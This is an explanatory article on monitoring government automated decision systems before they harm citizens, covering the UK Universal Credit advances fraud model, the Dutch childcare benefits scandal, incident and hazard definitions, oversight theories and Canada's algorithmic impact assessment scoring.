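# Monitoring government AI systems before they harm citizens

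## What does it mean to monitor a government AI system before it does harm?

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whose tax return an official examines and which jobseekers get support. Some of this software uses machine learning to derive patterns from past cases, and some applies fixed rules that people wrote in advance. A public decision system is software of either kind whose output decides or shapes a public body's decision about a person. The public body that uses the system is the deployer, and the organisation that builds or sells it is the provider, though one body can be both. Monitoring means measuring what such a system does while it runs, including what happens to the people whose cases it processes, so that somebody can correct a fault or switch the system off.

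Public bodies do not always know which automated systems they use. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, surveyed Dutch public service bodies about automated risk selection tools, which pick out cases for extra attention. Of the fifty that answered, 22% used such tools, 68% did not, and 10% did not know. The response was too low for firm percentages, but some bodies told the researchers in interviews that they were still drawing up an inventory. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit, based on five years of real decisions, of a public employment system, also describes evidence on how such systems behave inside an organisation as limited, even after well-known cases such as SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying welfare fraud that a court in The Hague found unlawful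 in 2020.

### One case, from claim to appeal

People who claim Universal Credit, a British state benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million of these advances in the financial year 2024/25. It uses a machine-learning model to screen requests for fraud before paying them. DWP has partly published how this system works in a public record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which describes the path of a request.

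When a request for an advance arrives, data from the claim goes to the model in real time. The model returns a score, which is the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. If the request falls into the high-risk class, the system refers it to a DWP employee. That referral is a flag, an output that singles out a case for review, refusal or other special treatment. The employee looks at all the available information and approves or declines the advance. DWP mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones, and doesn't tell the employee the score or that the model made the referral. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and DWP decides separately whether the person is entitled to Universal Credit. The claimant can also appeal in the usual way, as there is no separate procedure for cases that went through the model.

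A fault can enter at any of these steps, and each step offers a different chance to catch it. The claim data may be wrong or out of date, which a comparison with the original documents would show before the model runs. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier advance requests, so the model can repeat systematic mistakes in those decisions. Testers can look for these mistakes using cases whose true answer they know. Once the model flags claims, the agency can check whom it picks out, and how often, before a caseworker opens a file. The caseworker can then reject the flag, which is the last check before a decision. After the decision, a letter that gives reasons lets the claimant spot a mistake, and an appeal can reverse it, but by then the person has gone without the money. A successful appeal also corrects only one case unless someone reports the result to the people who run the model.

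Systems with fixed rules follow much the same path but fail differently. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes Avola, a rule engine that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality consult when deciding whether someone is eligible for welfare. Avola encodes the written law on eligibility, and legal experts validate the encoding. A mistake in the encoding would give the same wrong answer to every applicant in the same situation. A test could easily reproduce such a mistake, but if nobody ran the test, the mistake could affect many people.

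Much depends on whether the caseworker actually checks the system's recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges this by how often human reviewers are recorded rejecting them. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets a different condition in its opinion on tax returns, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). An official must review the automated selection before it has consequences, and must understand it well enough to judge whether it was right in that case. The opinion does not bind Britain's DWP, whose practice tends in the opposite direction. A DWP caseworker who does not know that a model sent the file cannot defer to its score, but also cannot notice that the model keeps sending the wrong files. Under that design, whoever monitors the statistics has to notice those errors.

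### Being picked for a check is already an effect

A deployer may argue that a flag harms nobody because a person still makes the decision. A substantial share of the Dutch bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed take roughly this view. They see no connection between a tool that sets priorities for staff and how staff then assess the case. The researchers did not test whether this is true in practice.

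Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judges whether a decision significantly affects someone by how serious its effects are. The extra trouble of a light, routine, expected check does not normally affect someone significantly, nor does a greater chance that a mistake in their papers is found. A higher chance of serious consequences can, as can effects that last, recur or carry over into another setting. For example, the tool may repeatedly select the same citizen, who has to send in documents each time. The authority considers the effects a type of decision could have, even if they have not yet occurred, so a deployer can apply the test in advance.

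Lawyers still disagree about when selecting someone for closer investigation counts as a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Drouen and colleagues, F. Çapkurt, a critic of the Dutch opinion, argues that the selection may itself be such a decision if the investigation results solely from a profiling algorithm's output. Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani also think the case law best supports treating selection as a decision, provided that it affects the person significantly.

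Under either reading, a count of the people affected has to start with everyone flagged, not just those refused. In DWP's system, the typical delay from a wrong flag looks short. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), claimants who are flagged by the model and then approved by a caseworker get their money a median of one day later than claimants not picked out by any fraud control. But the median reveals little about the longest waits, which matter because people ask for advances when they need help with their bills.

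### Four meanings of "before harm"

The word "before" can refer to four different moments. Because of this ambiguity, it may seem impossible to monitor a system in use before it affects anyone if even a flag has effects.

A government AI system can first do harm when someone acts on its output. Before then, an agency can do a shadow run, in which it runs the system on live cases and records the scores, but staff don't use them and decide as they always have. This lets operators observe the system without changing any claimant's decision.

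The next stage is when a decision takes effect. DWP's review belongs to this stage because the employee sees the request before payment. If the model is wrong and the employee overrules it, the claimant has to wait but still gets the money.

A decision that has taken effect may still be reversible. The OECD explainer *Name it to tame it* includes reversibility among the dimensions of harm, along with severity, scale and the potential to recur. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it cannot give back a home the claimant lost in the meantime. How much time the agency has to correct the mistake depends on how long the claimant can manage without the payment.

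"Before harm" can also mean before a fault spreads from a few people to many. A public decision system repeats the same fault every month in every case that fits, so catching it in the first month spares everyone it would have affected later. This is the least comfortable of the meanings, because some people have already been hurt. Much statistical monitoring still works this way, since a rate can be measured only after the system has processed a number of cases.

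### Hazards and incidents

The OECD formally distinguishes possible harm from actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

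Under this definition, financial loss counts as harm to property and psychological harm counts as harm to health, so an incident doesn't require physical injury. Small incidents can also add up to a serious one, so the definition suits welfare systems, which may make many small mistakes.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats any distinction between citizens that lacks an objective justification as discrimination, which is prohibited. Under the clause on rights, a system that selects people in that way has arguably caused an incident as soon as it flags someone, before any caseworker looks at the file. The time between hazard and incident may therefore be very short for discrimination, and only a shadow run or an even earlier test comes before the incident.

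Sources disagree on whether near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are hazards or incidents. Perset and Aranda class them as hazards, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The OECD's usage suits early monitoring better because it has a separate word, "hazard", for the stage before anyone is harmed. Public collections of incidents are of limited help at that stage. The OECD's own monitor identifies cases from news outlets (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*), and a hazard inside a benefits office seldom makes the news.

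Deployers have to look for such hazards themselves or let others look. An impact assessment is a structured prediction of whom a system may affect and how, written before the system is used and updated later. An audit is a systematic examination of a system against stated criteria by someone who did not build it. Both can go out of date because of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to correct outcomes, that can make the system less accurate. If rents rise sharply, for example, a model trained on older claims may give ordinary new ones high scores. Partly for this reason, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose continuous auditing, which would differ little from monitoring. Auditors would keep estimating the risk that a running system breaks a set limit on fairness or safety, and would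 state how uncertain their estimates are.

### The state of monitoring practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. By this definition, a pilot with a few hundred claimants is post-deployment, and a shadow run on live cases arguably is too, so monitoring after deployment can still come before harm.

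The researchers derived six categories of monitoring from 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with participants from federal agencies, industry, universities and civil society. The examples in the right-hand column apply the categories to a benefits agency.

| Category | What it measures | Example in a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do flagged claims still contain more errors than the rest? |
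| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Does the claim data arrive complete and on time? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often do caseworkers overturn a flag? |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Have fraudsters learned which answers avoid a flag? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Do decision letters contain what the law requires? |
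| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Do eligible people stop applying? |

Practitioners agree that monitoring is needed but lack validated methods for it. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, methods and even terminology as nascent. Workshop participants found that it was often unclear what to monitor, and they wanted agreed thresholds at which a deviation triggers a review. How monitoring relates to auditing remains an open question. These findings apply particularly to generative AI, which produces text or images. Monitoring may be somewhat easier for older models that score claims, because engineers already had automated tools for monitoring traditional machine learning. But benefits systems still face the full problem of obtaining ground truth, the verified correct answer for each case, which often arrives late, is expensive or never arrives at all.

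### Counting flags in a fictional agency

A fictional benefits agency scores 10,000 claims a month and sends the 500 with the highest scores to caseworkers for review. In one month, 300 of the 10,000 claims contain a real error or fraud, and the counts are as follows.

| | Real error or fraud | Correct claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
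| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The selection rate is the share of claims that the system flags (500 of 10,000, or 5%). The hit rate is the share of flagged claims in which a review finds an error or fraud (100 of 500, or 20%). The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags (400 of 9,700, or about 4.1%).

The same month's results can look good or bad depending on which rate one picks. If the agency picked 500 claims at random, it could expect to find 15 with something wrong, so the system does nearly seven times better than chance. A claimant whose papers are in order has only about a 4% chance of being reviewed. Yet four out of five reviews are of claimants like this, and if every month is like this one, the agency wrongly flags 4,800 claims a year.

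The agency sees only part of the table. It sets the overall selection rate by choosing to review 500 claims, so the rate stays at 5% however badly the model performs. That rate can give a warning only when it is broken down by group of claimants. The reviews give the hit rate. The 200 missed cases stay hidden unless the agency also checks a random control sample of claims, chosen regardless of the system's output. Strictly, the agency needs that sample to calculate the false-positive rate too, although a rough estimate without it will be close while errors are rare.

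DWP compares the first two measures between groups, calling the selection rate the "predicted positive rate" and the hit rate the "true discovery rate". It found that in 2024/25 the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, while the hit rate for the older group was 0.58 times as high. Together, the higher selection rate and lower hit rate suggest that the model picks out too many legitimate requests from older people. A higher selection rate alone might reflect more fraud among the claims in a group. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it.

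The model also flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, with no significant difference in hit rate. The IMA, a British watchdog for citizens' rights, later received assurances from DWP that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). Both can be true, because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality. It is therefore still necessary to count how often a model flags each group, even when the characteristic that defines the group is left out of the data.

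Even the hit rate can be wrong, because DWP counts a flag as correct when a caseworker refuses the advance. If the caseworker refuses a legitimate request, DWP records a false alarm as a success. The figure stays wrong unless an appeal or a second reviewer exposes the mistake and someone corrects the count.

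## Why not wait until harm shows and then correct it?

Governments already have ways to correct mistakes after they happen. A claimant can appeal, a court can award damages, and parliament can compensate a whole group. Waiting avoids spending money on problems that never arise, and whoever corrects a fault knows what it was. People who want earlier action have to explain why this isn't good enough for public decision systems.

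### The argument for acting early

Their argument has four premises:

1. Citizens cannot switch to another state.
2. Software repeats a fault in every case that fits, which may mean thousands of people.
3. People often cannot see that an algorithm played any part in their case.
4. Money cannot restore some losses, such as a home, good health or years with a child.

When the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits, the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, cited the fact that citizens cannot choose whether to deal with the government. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the authority considered the violations worse for that reason. A bank that treats people badly can see that it is losing customers, while a benefits office gets no such signal. But the lack of choice alone gives little reason to act before harm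 occurs rather than correct it afterward. If appeals were quick and everyone used them, a claimant with nowhere else to go could still get a mistake corrected.

When an AI system repeats a fault across many cases, the harm multiplies, but an agency that has found the fault can correct every affected case at once. It can't do that with the separate misjudgements of five hundred caseworkers. Repetition is therefore a better reason to find a fault early than to hold back the first case.

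The main reasons not to wait are that people may not see the fault and the loss may be irreparable. If people can't see the fault, few complain and correction starts late. If the loss is irreparable, even a prompt and generous correction fails. An agency can safely wait for complaints about software that sends letters to the wrong address, because people notice and a second letter solves the problem. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the fault was hard to see and correction could not undo the harm.

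### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. The tax administration's benefits office paid within eight weeks, before it could check a claim, and reclaimed any excess much later, which left the system open to abuse. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political choices. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

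In 2013 the office began using a risk classification model. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared new applications with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare, and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Every month employees manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see which indicators had produced a score. During the check the office could hold back payment, and it usually asked the parent for documents. The office's director told the authority that the model's purpose was to catch mistakes early to spare parents large repayments later.

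The Dutch tax office read the law on childcare benefit as all or nothing, according to *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. If she had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her share, the office could reclaim the full €12,000, while a proportionate correction would have cost her a few hundred euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019. The office also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and normally refused them an affordable payment plan.

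The model and the rules made each other's effects worse. When the model flagged a family, an employee asked for papers, and under the rules one missing paper could leave the family owing a year's benefit. The office also kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the training data. If it labelled applications from families who failed the all-or-nothing test as incorrect, which seems likely, the model learned to flag more families like them.

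One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax administration told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it had used this indicator since 2013. The authority could confirm this only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough by itself to make it high. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality simply as Dutch. The authority judged the indicator discriminatory, and unnecessary because the tax administration could have used less intrusive data. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which none of the model's indicators measured.

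Officials also used nationality without the model. A team called CAF, set up in 2013 to find organised fraud, often investigated childcare providers and the parents who used them. In July 2013 the office ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases. In two investigations, officials responded to a fraud tip by requesting data on every applicant of a certain nationality. The authority found this use of nationality discriminatory as well.

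### Warnings from 2016 onwards

In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax administration kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, as Nextens reported. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them people of foreign origin.

More warnings came in 2017. In March Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote an internal memo concluding that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. In April somebody tipped off the data protection authority. In July the tax administration assured the authority in writing that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The National Ombudsman then criticised the office's treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh. The office's director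 did not admit to the authority until April 2019 that the July 2017 assurances had been wrong or incomplete.

The nationality indicator had already dropped out of the model in October 2018, though apparently not because of any warning. The tax administration explained that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors, so it was dropped when staff retrained the model. This did not necessarily end the unequal selection, since *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) points out that a feature such as a postal code can stand in for nationality.

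### How many families, and at what cost

According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. The scandal brought down the government. By the end of 2025, the state had fully assessed nearly 70,000 applicants and recognised 43,753 parents as victims, the state secretary for finance told parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

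The true number of victims is in dispute. The newspaper NRC concluded from seven closely involved sources and internal documents that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The state had compensated these parents assuming that the office stopped their benefit without writing to them first, but its records showed that many had received letters. Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of the recovery, rejects this account in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that the records prove only that the office sent a standard letter, and that an exact answer would require fully reassessing every parent, which she refuses to order. The evidence is now too old and too painful to reopen. If NRC is right, wrongly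 recognising these parents also hurt real victims by delaying their help, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

The recovery had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Recognised parents receive €40,400 on average, and about 60% of them receive the minimum of €30,000. These basic payments came to just over €1.7 billion, roughly a quarter of the spending so far.

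The process has been slow and inaccurate despite the money spent on it. A quick first test rejected 14,805 parents whom the fuller assessment later recognised. Judges have ordered the recovery office to decide a case by a deadline 17,937 times, and the office missed 14,083 of those deadlines. According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), the government will probably miss its target of paying all compensation by the end of 2027, and each extra year costs about €200 million.

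Some of the harm is to children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who recently came home from a foster family. The government had promised to reassess all the files on removed children but is not doing so for now. It plans to apologise in January 2027 to the children of affected families whom the authorities took into care, according to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). Debt is seldom the only reason for a removal, so it is hard to establish how many the scandal caused. But a court in The Hague ruled on 25 November 2026 that the state is liable for the harm done to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the judgment (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

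### What the model did, and what the law and officials did

Amnesty International called the model a small but important and neglected part of this scandal in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). That is more careful than describing it as a scandal about an algorithm, as people often do.

A rough calculation supports this. If the model sent 100 applications a month to employees from January 2013 until the authority's report in July 2020, it sent about 9,000. The state has recognised almost five times as many parents as victims, and some of the 9,000 must have passed the check. The estimate could be too low, because the office also said that in principle it checked all scores above 0.8. Even so, the model probably did not select most of the victims. The harm clearly attributable to the model is discriminatory selection, along with the delays and demands for paperwork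 that followed.

How the office and the courts interpreted the law determined the size of the debts, so a family selected at random would have faced the same ruinous debt over the same missing receipt.

Officials caused much of the remaining harm through actions that don't require a model. The Ministerie van Financiën letter lists five signs that the office was biased against a parent: it stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, asked for too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

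Someone monitoring only the model could have found the nationality indicator by asking for the scorecard, which listed each indicator and its points, but would have missed most of the damage. To see that, they would have had to follow the flagged families and compare the amount of each reclaim with the size of the mistake. The office could have measured this ratio within the first year.

### How long faulty systems run

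| System | In use from | Stopped | Time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, automated findings of unemployment fraud in Michigan | October 2013 | August 2015 | Just under 2 years | The agency ended fully automated findings after people sued |
| Robodebt, Australian welfare debts calculated from averaged income | July 2016 | November 2019 | Over 3 years | The government gave up averaging as sole proof during a court challenge |
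| Nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare model | 2013 | October 2018 | About 5 years | It no longer predicted errors |
| SyRI, Dutch welfare fraud detection | 2014 | February 2020 | 5 to 6 years | A court found it unlawful |
| Dutch student grant checks, which used a risk profile | 2012 | June 2023 | About 11 years | The minister suspended the profile after press reports |

The table shows that outside correction can take years, even in countries with independent courts and a free press. It cannot show how long a typical fault lasts, because these cases are notorious and an agency that withdraws a bad system after two weeks seldom makes the news. Only the nationality indicator was removed because of an agency's own routine measurements, which tested accuracy rather than fairness.

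### Prior rules or later liability

Steven Shavell, who studies law and economics at Harvard, set out the standard version of this question in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A society can set safety rules in advance, or it can make people pay for the harm they cause so that they have a reason to be careful. Shavell named four conditions that determine which approach works better. He was writing about private parties, so the conditions need some adjustment for a government agency.

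- **Knowledge.** If those who run an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, liability is better because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Deployers ought to know their own systems best. Yet one in ten Dutch bodies in the survey by Drouen and colleagues did not know whether they used risk selection tools.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters poorly if the harm could exceed what the responsible party owns. A state can nearly always pay, as the Dutch budget shows. But taxpayers bear the cost, and the manager who approved the system doesn't, so the deterrent may be weak anyway.
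- **Escape from suit.** Liability also fails if the responsible party is unlikely to face a claim. Shavell's reasons were that harm may be spread thinly over many people, appear only after a long time, or be hard to trace to its cause. All of these are common with a hidden fault in a benefits system.
- **Administrative cost.** Regulation costs money whether or not anything goes wrong, while the courts are needed only after harm. This usually favours liability. The advantage disappears if one fault creates tens of thousands of cases that officials have to reconstruct one at a time.

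Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favoured liability, that the other two conditions favoured regulation, and that a sensible society would use both. For public decision systems, the chance that those responsible will never be sued seems decisive. The Dutch recovery was very expensive, but it followed one of the worst cases on record, so it cannot show what liability costs on average.

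### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz defended a form of waiting in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Other scholars had complained that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress was supervising them by other means. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations by examining a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains.

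McCubbins and Schwartz thought that alarms often work better, for several reasons. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that harms nobody, and it can examine only a small sample, so it misses many harmful violations. Alarms leave most of the work of looking to people who have an interest in the result. Laws are also often vague about their goals, and complaints show legislators which violations people mind. McCubbins and Schwartz knew of the objection that the network of alarms had mainly served the well off, but thought that new groups had since widened it.

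The Dutch case supports part of this theory. Outsiders did raise the alarm, first a childminding agency and a nursery, which could see many families at once. One parent whose benefit stopped had no way of knowing that it had also stopped for half the families at the nursery. But the theory also depends on somebody responding to the alarm, and the tax administration answered the authority's questions with a false assurance. The authority took over three years from the first tip to its report.

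In 1984 a patrol meant people reading files, so it could cover only a small sample. Software can now count flags for every group of claimants each night at almost no cost. The objection that patrols cover too little is therefore much weaker for flags that a computer has recorded. It still holds for what caseworkers do afterwards, because somebody usually has to read files to check that.

### Control is easiest when least is known

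The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become part of how people live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. A benefits agency is in this position once it has reassigned the staff who checked claims by hand and signed a five-year contract with its AI provider.

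Santoro (2026), a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that supervising visible outcomes comes too late, because by then somebody has already fixed what the system optimises and which data it uses. He wants limits built in beforehand, including thresholds at which a system pauses automatically. His main example is an invented city, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Design choices can also remain easy to change technically. An update removed the nationality indicator from the Dutch model, but the organisation around the software was much harder to change. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue more narrowly in *Can AI be Auditable?* that if auditors come in only after deployment, the remedy may be delayed while harm spreads.

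Collingridge thought that prediction would mostly fail, so he recommended decisions that are easy to reverse, with monitoring to discover mistakes quickly. For an agency, this means starting small, keeping the old procedure ready to restart and avoiding contracts with penalties for leaving. His dilemma is also milder here than for a wholly new technology, because agencies have used risk scores for well over a decade and know many of the typical faults, such as unequal selection and flagged cases in which investigators find nothing.

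### The case for waiting

Acting early also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because reporters can't interview the people who would have benefited from a system that was never launched.

Many alarms will be false. Suppose a government tests 50 new systems before launch and 2 of them have a serious fault. The test catches 90% of faulty systems and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. On average it will stop 1.8 faulty systems and 4.8 sound ones, so nearly three out of four stops are mistakes. Testing is worthwhile only if a faulty system does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a sound one does good (4.8 divided by 1.8). That may easily be true of a system that can ruin families, but it may not be true of one that answers routine questions.

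Delay can also hurt the people caution is meant to protect. If a new system would pay correct claims three weeks sooner, each month of further testing means another month's claimants wait three weeks longer than they need to, and some will fall behind on rent. These losses can be as irreversible as those suffered by people who are wrongly flagged.

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society learns what is dangerous largely by trying things and correcting its errors. Forbidding any trial without a prior guarantee of safety, which he called "trial without error", prevents this learning. Nobody can list all the ways a system will fail before real people use it, and money spent guarding against imagined failures can't be spent on real ones. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people know both what is likely to go wrong and what to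 do about it. Otherwise he preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, criticized the logic of strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If a government must avoid every action that carries a risk, it can neither approve nor refuse a system, since both carry risks. Strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually new and vivid ones, and ignore others.

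The objection applies directly to *Welcome minister, the next Horizon scandal is here in your department* (Waller, 2024), an open letter to incoming British ministers. Horizon is the accounting software behind the wrongful convictions of many subpostmasters. Waller urges ministers to stop any system that poses any risk of harm to any citizen. Taken literally, this would also stop caseworkers from deciding claims, because they sometimes get them wrong. His other two tests, whether the system is lawful and whether somebody has proved it accurate enough, are much more useful.

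The human alternative may well be worse. In the Dutch case, people searched manually by nationality and stopped benefits without looking at individual cases. The model at least left evidence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight of its scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019, and could see how nationality affected the scores. The employee responsible for the manual searches said he had deleted them all to comply with data protection rules, so the authority could not establish how often he ran them or what he did with the results.

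### How each side answers the other

Supporters of early action can respond to concerns about false alarms by noting that an alarm need not end a project. It can lead to a two-week check, or to limiting the system to a few offices during an investigation, so a false alarm does much less harm. Sceptics will answer that temporary pauses tend to last, because officials take a personal risk by restarting a system but not by leaving it off. It would help to set a time limit on each pause and publish the harm caused by the delay.

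Wildavsky's argument depends on somebody noticing errors and correcting them. The Dutch tax administration ran a trial for years, but it denied the errors and learned very little from them. Wildavsky also favoured many small, independent trials, whereas a national benefits system is one large trial on people who did not volunteer. Sceptics can accept all this and still argue that it supports small trials and better feedback, which is close to what Collingridge recommended, rather than more prediction before launch. Both sides can agree on starting small and watching closely but disagree about how much evidence an agency needs before it uses a system on the first real claimant.

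The objection that human decisions may do more harm is harder to answer, and supporters of early action should concede most of it. An agency that demands proof that its software is fair, but not that its staff are, may keep the more harmful procedure. But staff and software often work together. In the Dutch case, employees wronged parents, and the model chose some of the families they dealt with. The fair comparison is therefore between employees with the model and employees without it, and an agency can use a random control sample to make it.

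Sunstein's objection defeats a rule against all risk, but he accepted that paying extra to keep options open can make sense when a loss may be irreversible or catastrophic. Acting and holding back can both cause irreversible harm, so an agency has to ask what each mistake would do to a particular person. A wrong flag that leads to a phone call is easy to put right, but if the same flag stops the rent money, the agency should want much stronger evidence before it relies on the system.

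An agency can make an uncertain system safer without improving its accuracy. In the Netherlands, a high score could lead the benefits office to withhold a parent's payment. If the office had kept paying while it checked, and later reclaimed only what the parent owed, a wrong flag would have meant some paperwork for most families. But more money would have gone to fraudsters, which Dutch politicians feared after the Bulgarian case.

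## What can an impact assessment reveal before a system goes live?

To complete an impact assessment before a system goes live, an agency's staff have to gather facts that are usually scattered among programmers, lawyers and caseworkers, such as which data the model uses and how long a refused claimant would go without money. They may find that nobody knows some of these facts. They can't measure how often the finished system will be wrong, because it hasn't decided any real cases yet. An assessment is therefore better at finding faults in the design than faults that appear only in use.

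### How Canada's assessment works

Canada's federal government has one of the most detailed assessments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them, including software with fixed rules. Departments use the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated on 28 May 2026. A department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps it takes to reduce that risk. It answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers fit the system it built, and must publish the second set of answers.

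The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording prepared for last year's revision. Many of the questions are factual. Staff have to state whether the algorithm uses protected characteristics, whether they have checked if other variables could stand in for these, and whether the agency could still do the work if the software failed. Other questions require judgement. Staff rate how strongly a decision could affect a person's rights, health or finances, how long the effects could last, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked somebody. They usually have to explain their ratings in writing.

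Each answer to a risk question adds points to a raw impact score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, including 10 for consultation. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score; otherwise, it keeps the raw score. It then divides the result by 169, and the percentage determines the system's impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact).

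### Scoring a study permit system

In November 2025 Canada's immigration department published an assessment of a model that helps process study permit extensions. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes the model as a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of yes-or-no questions. It confirms that routine applicants are eligible and sends everyone else to an officer. It never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, and an officer still checks every applicant for security risks and criminality before making the final decision.

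The assessment has a raw impact score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. The calculation has three steps:

1. The mitigation score is 90% of the maximum (69 of 77), so the department may take the deduction.
2. Deducting 15% from 58 leaves 49.3.
3. Dividing 49.3 by 169 gives 29%, which is Level II (26% to 50%).

Without the deduction, the result would have been 34%, which is also Level II. The deduction changes the level only for systems just above a boundary. For example, a raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers it to 48%, which is Level II.

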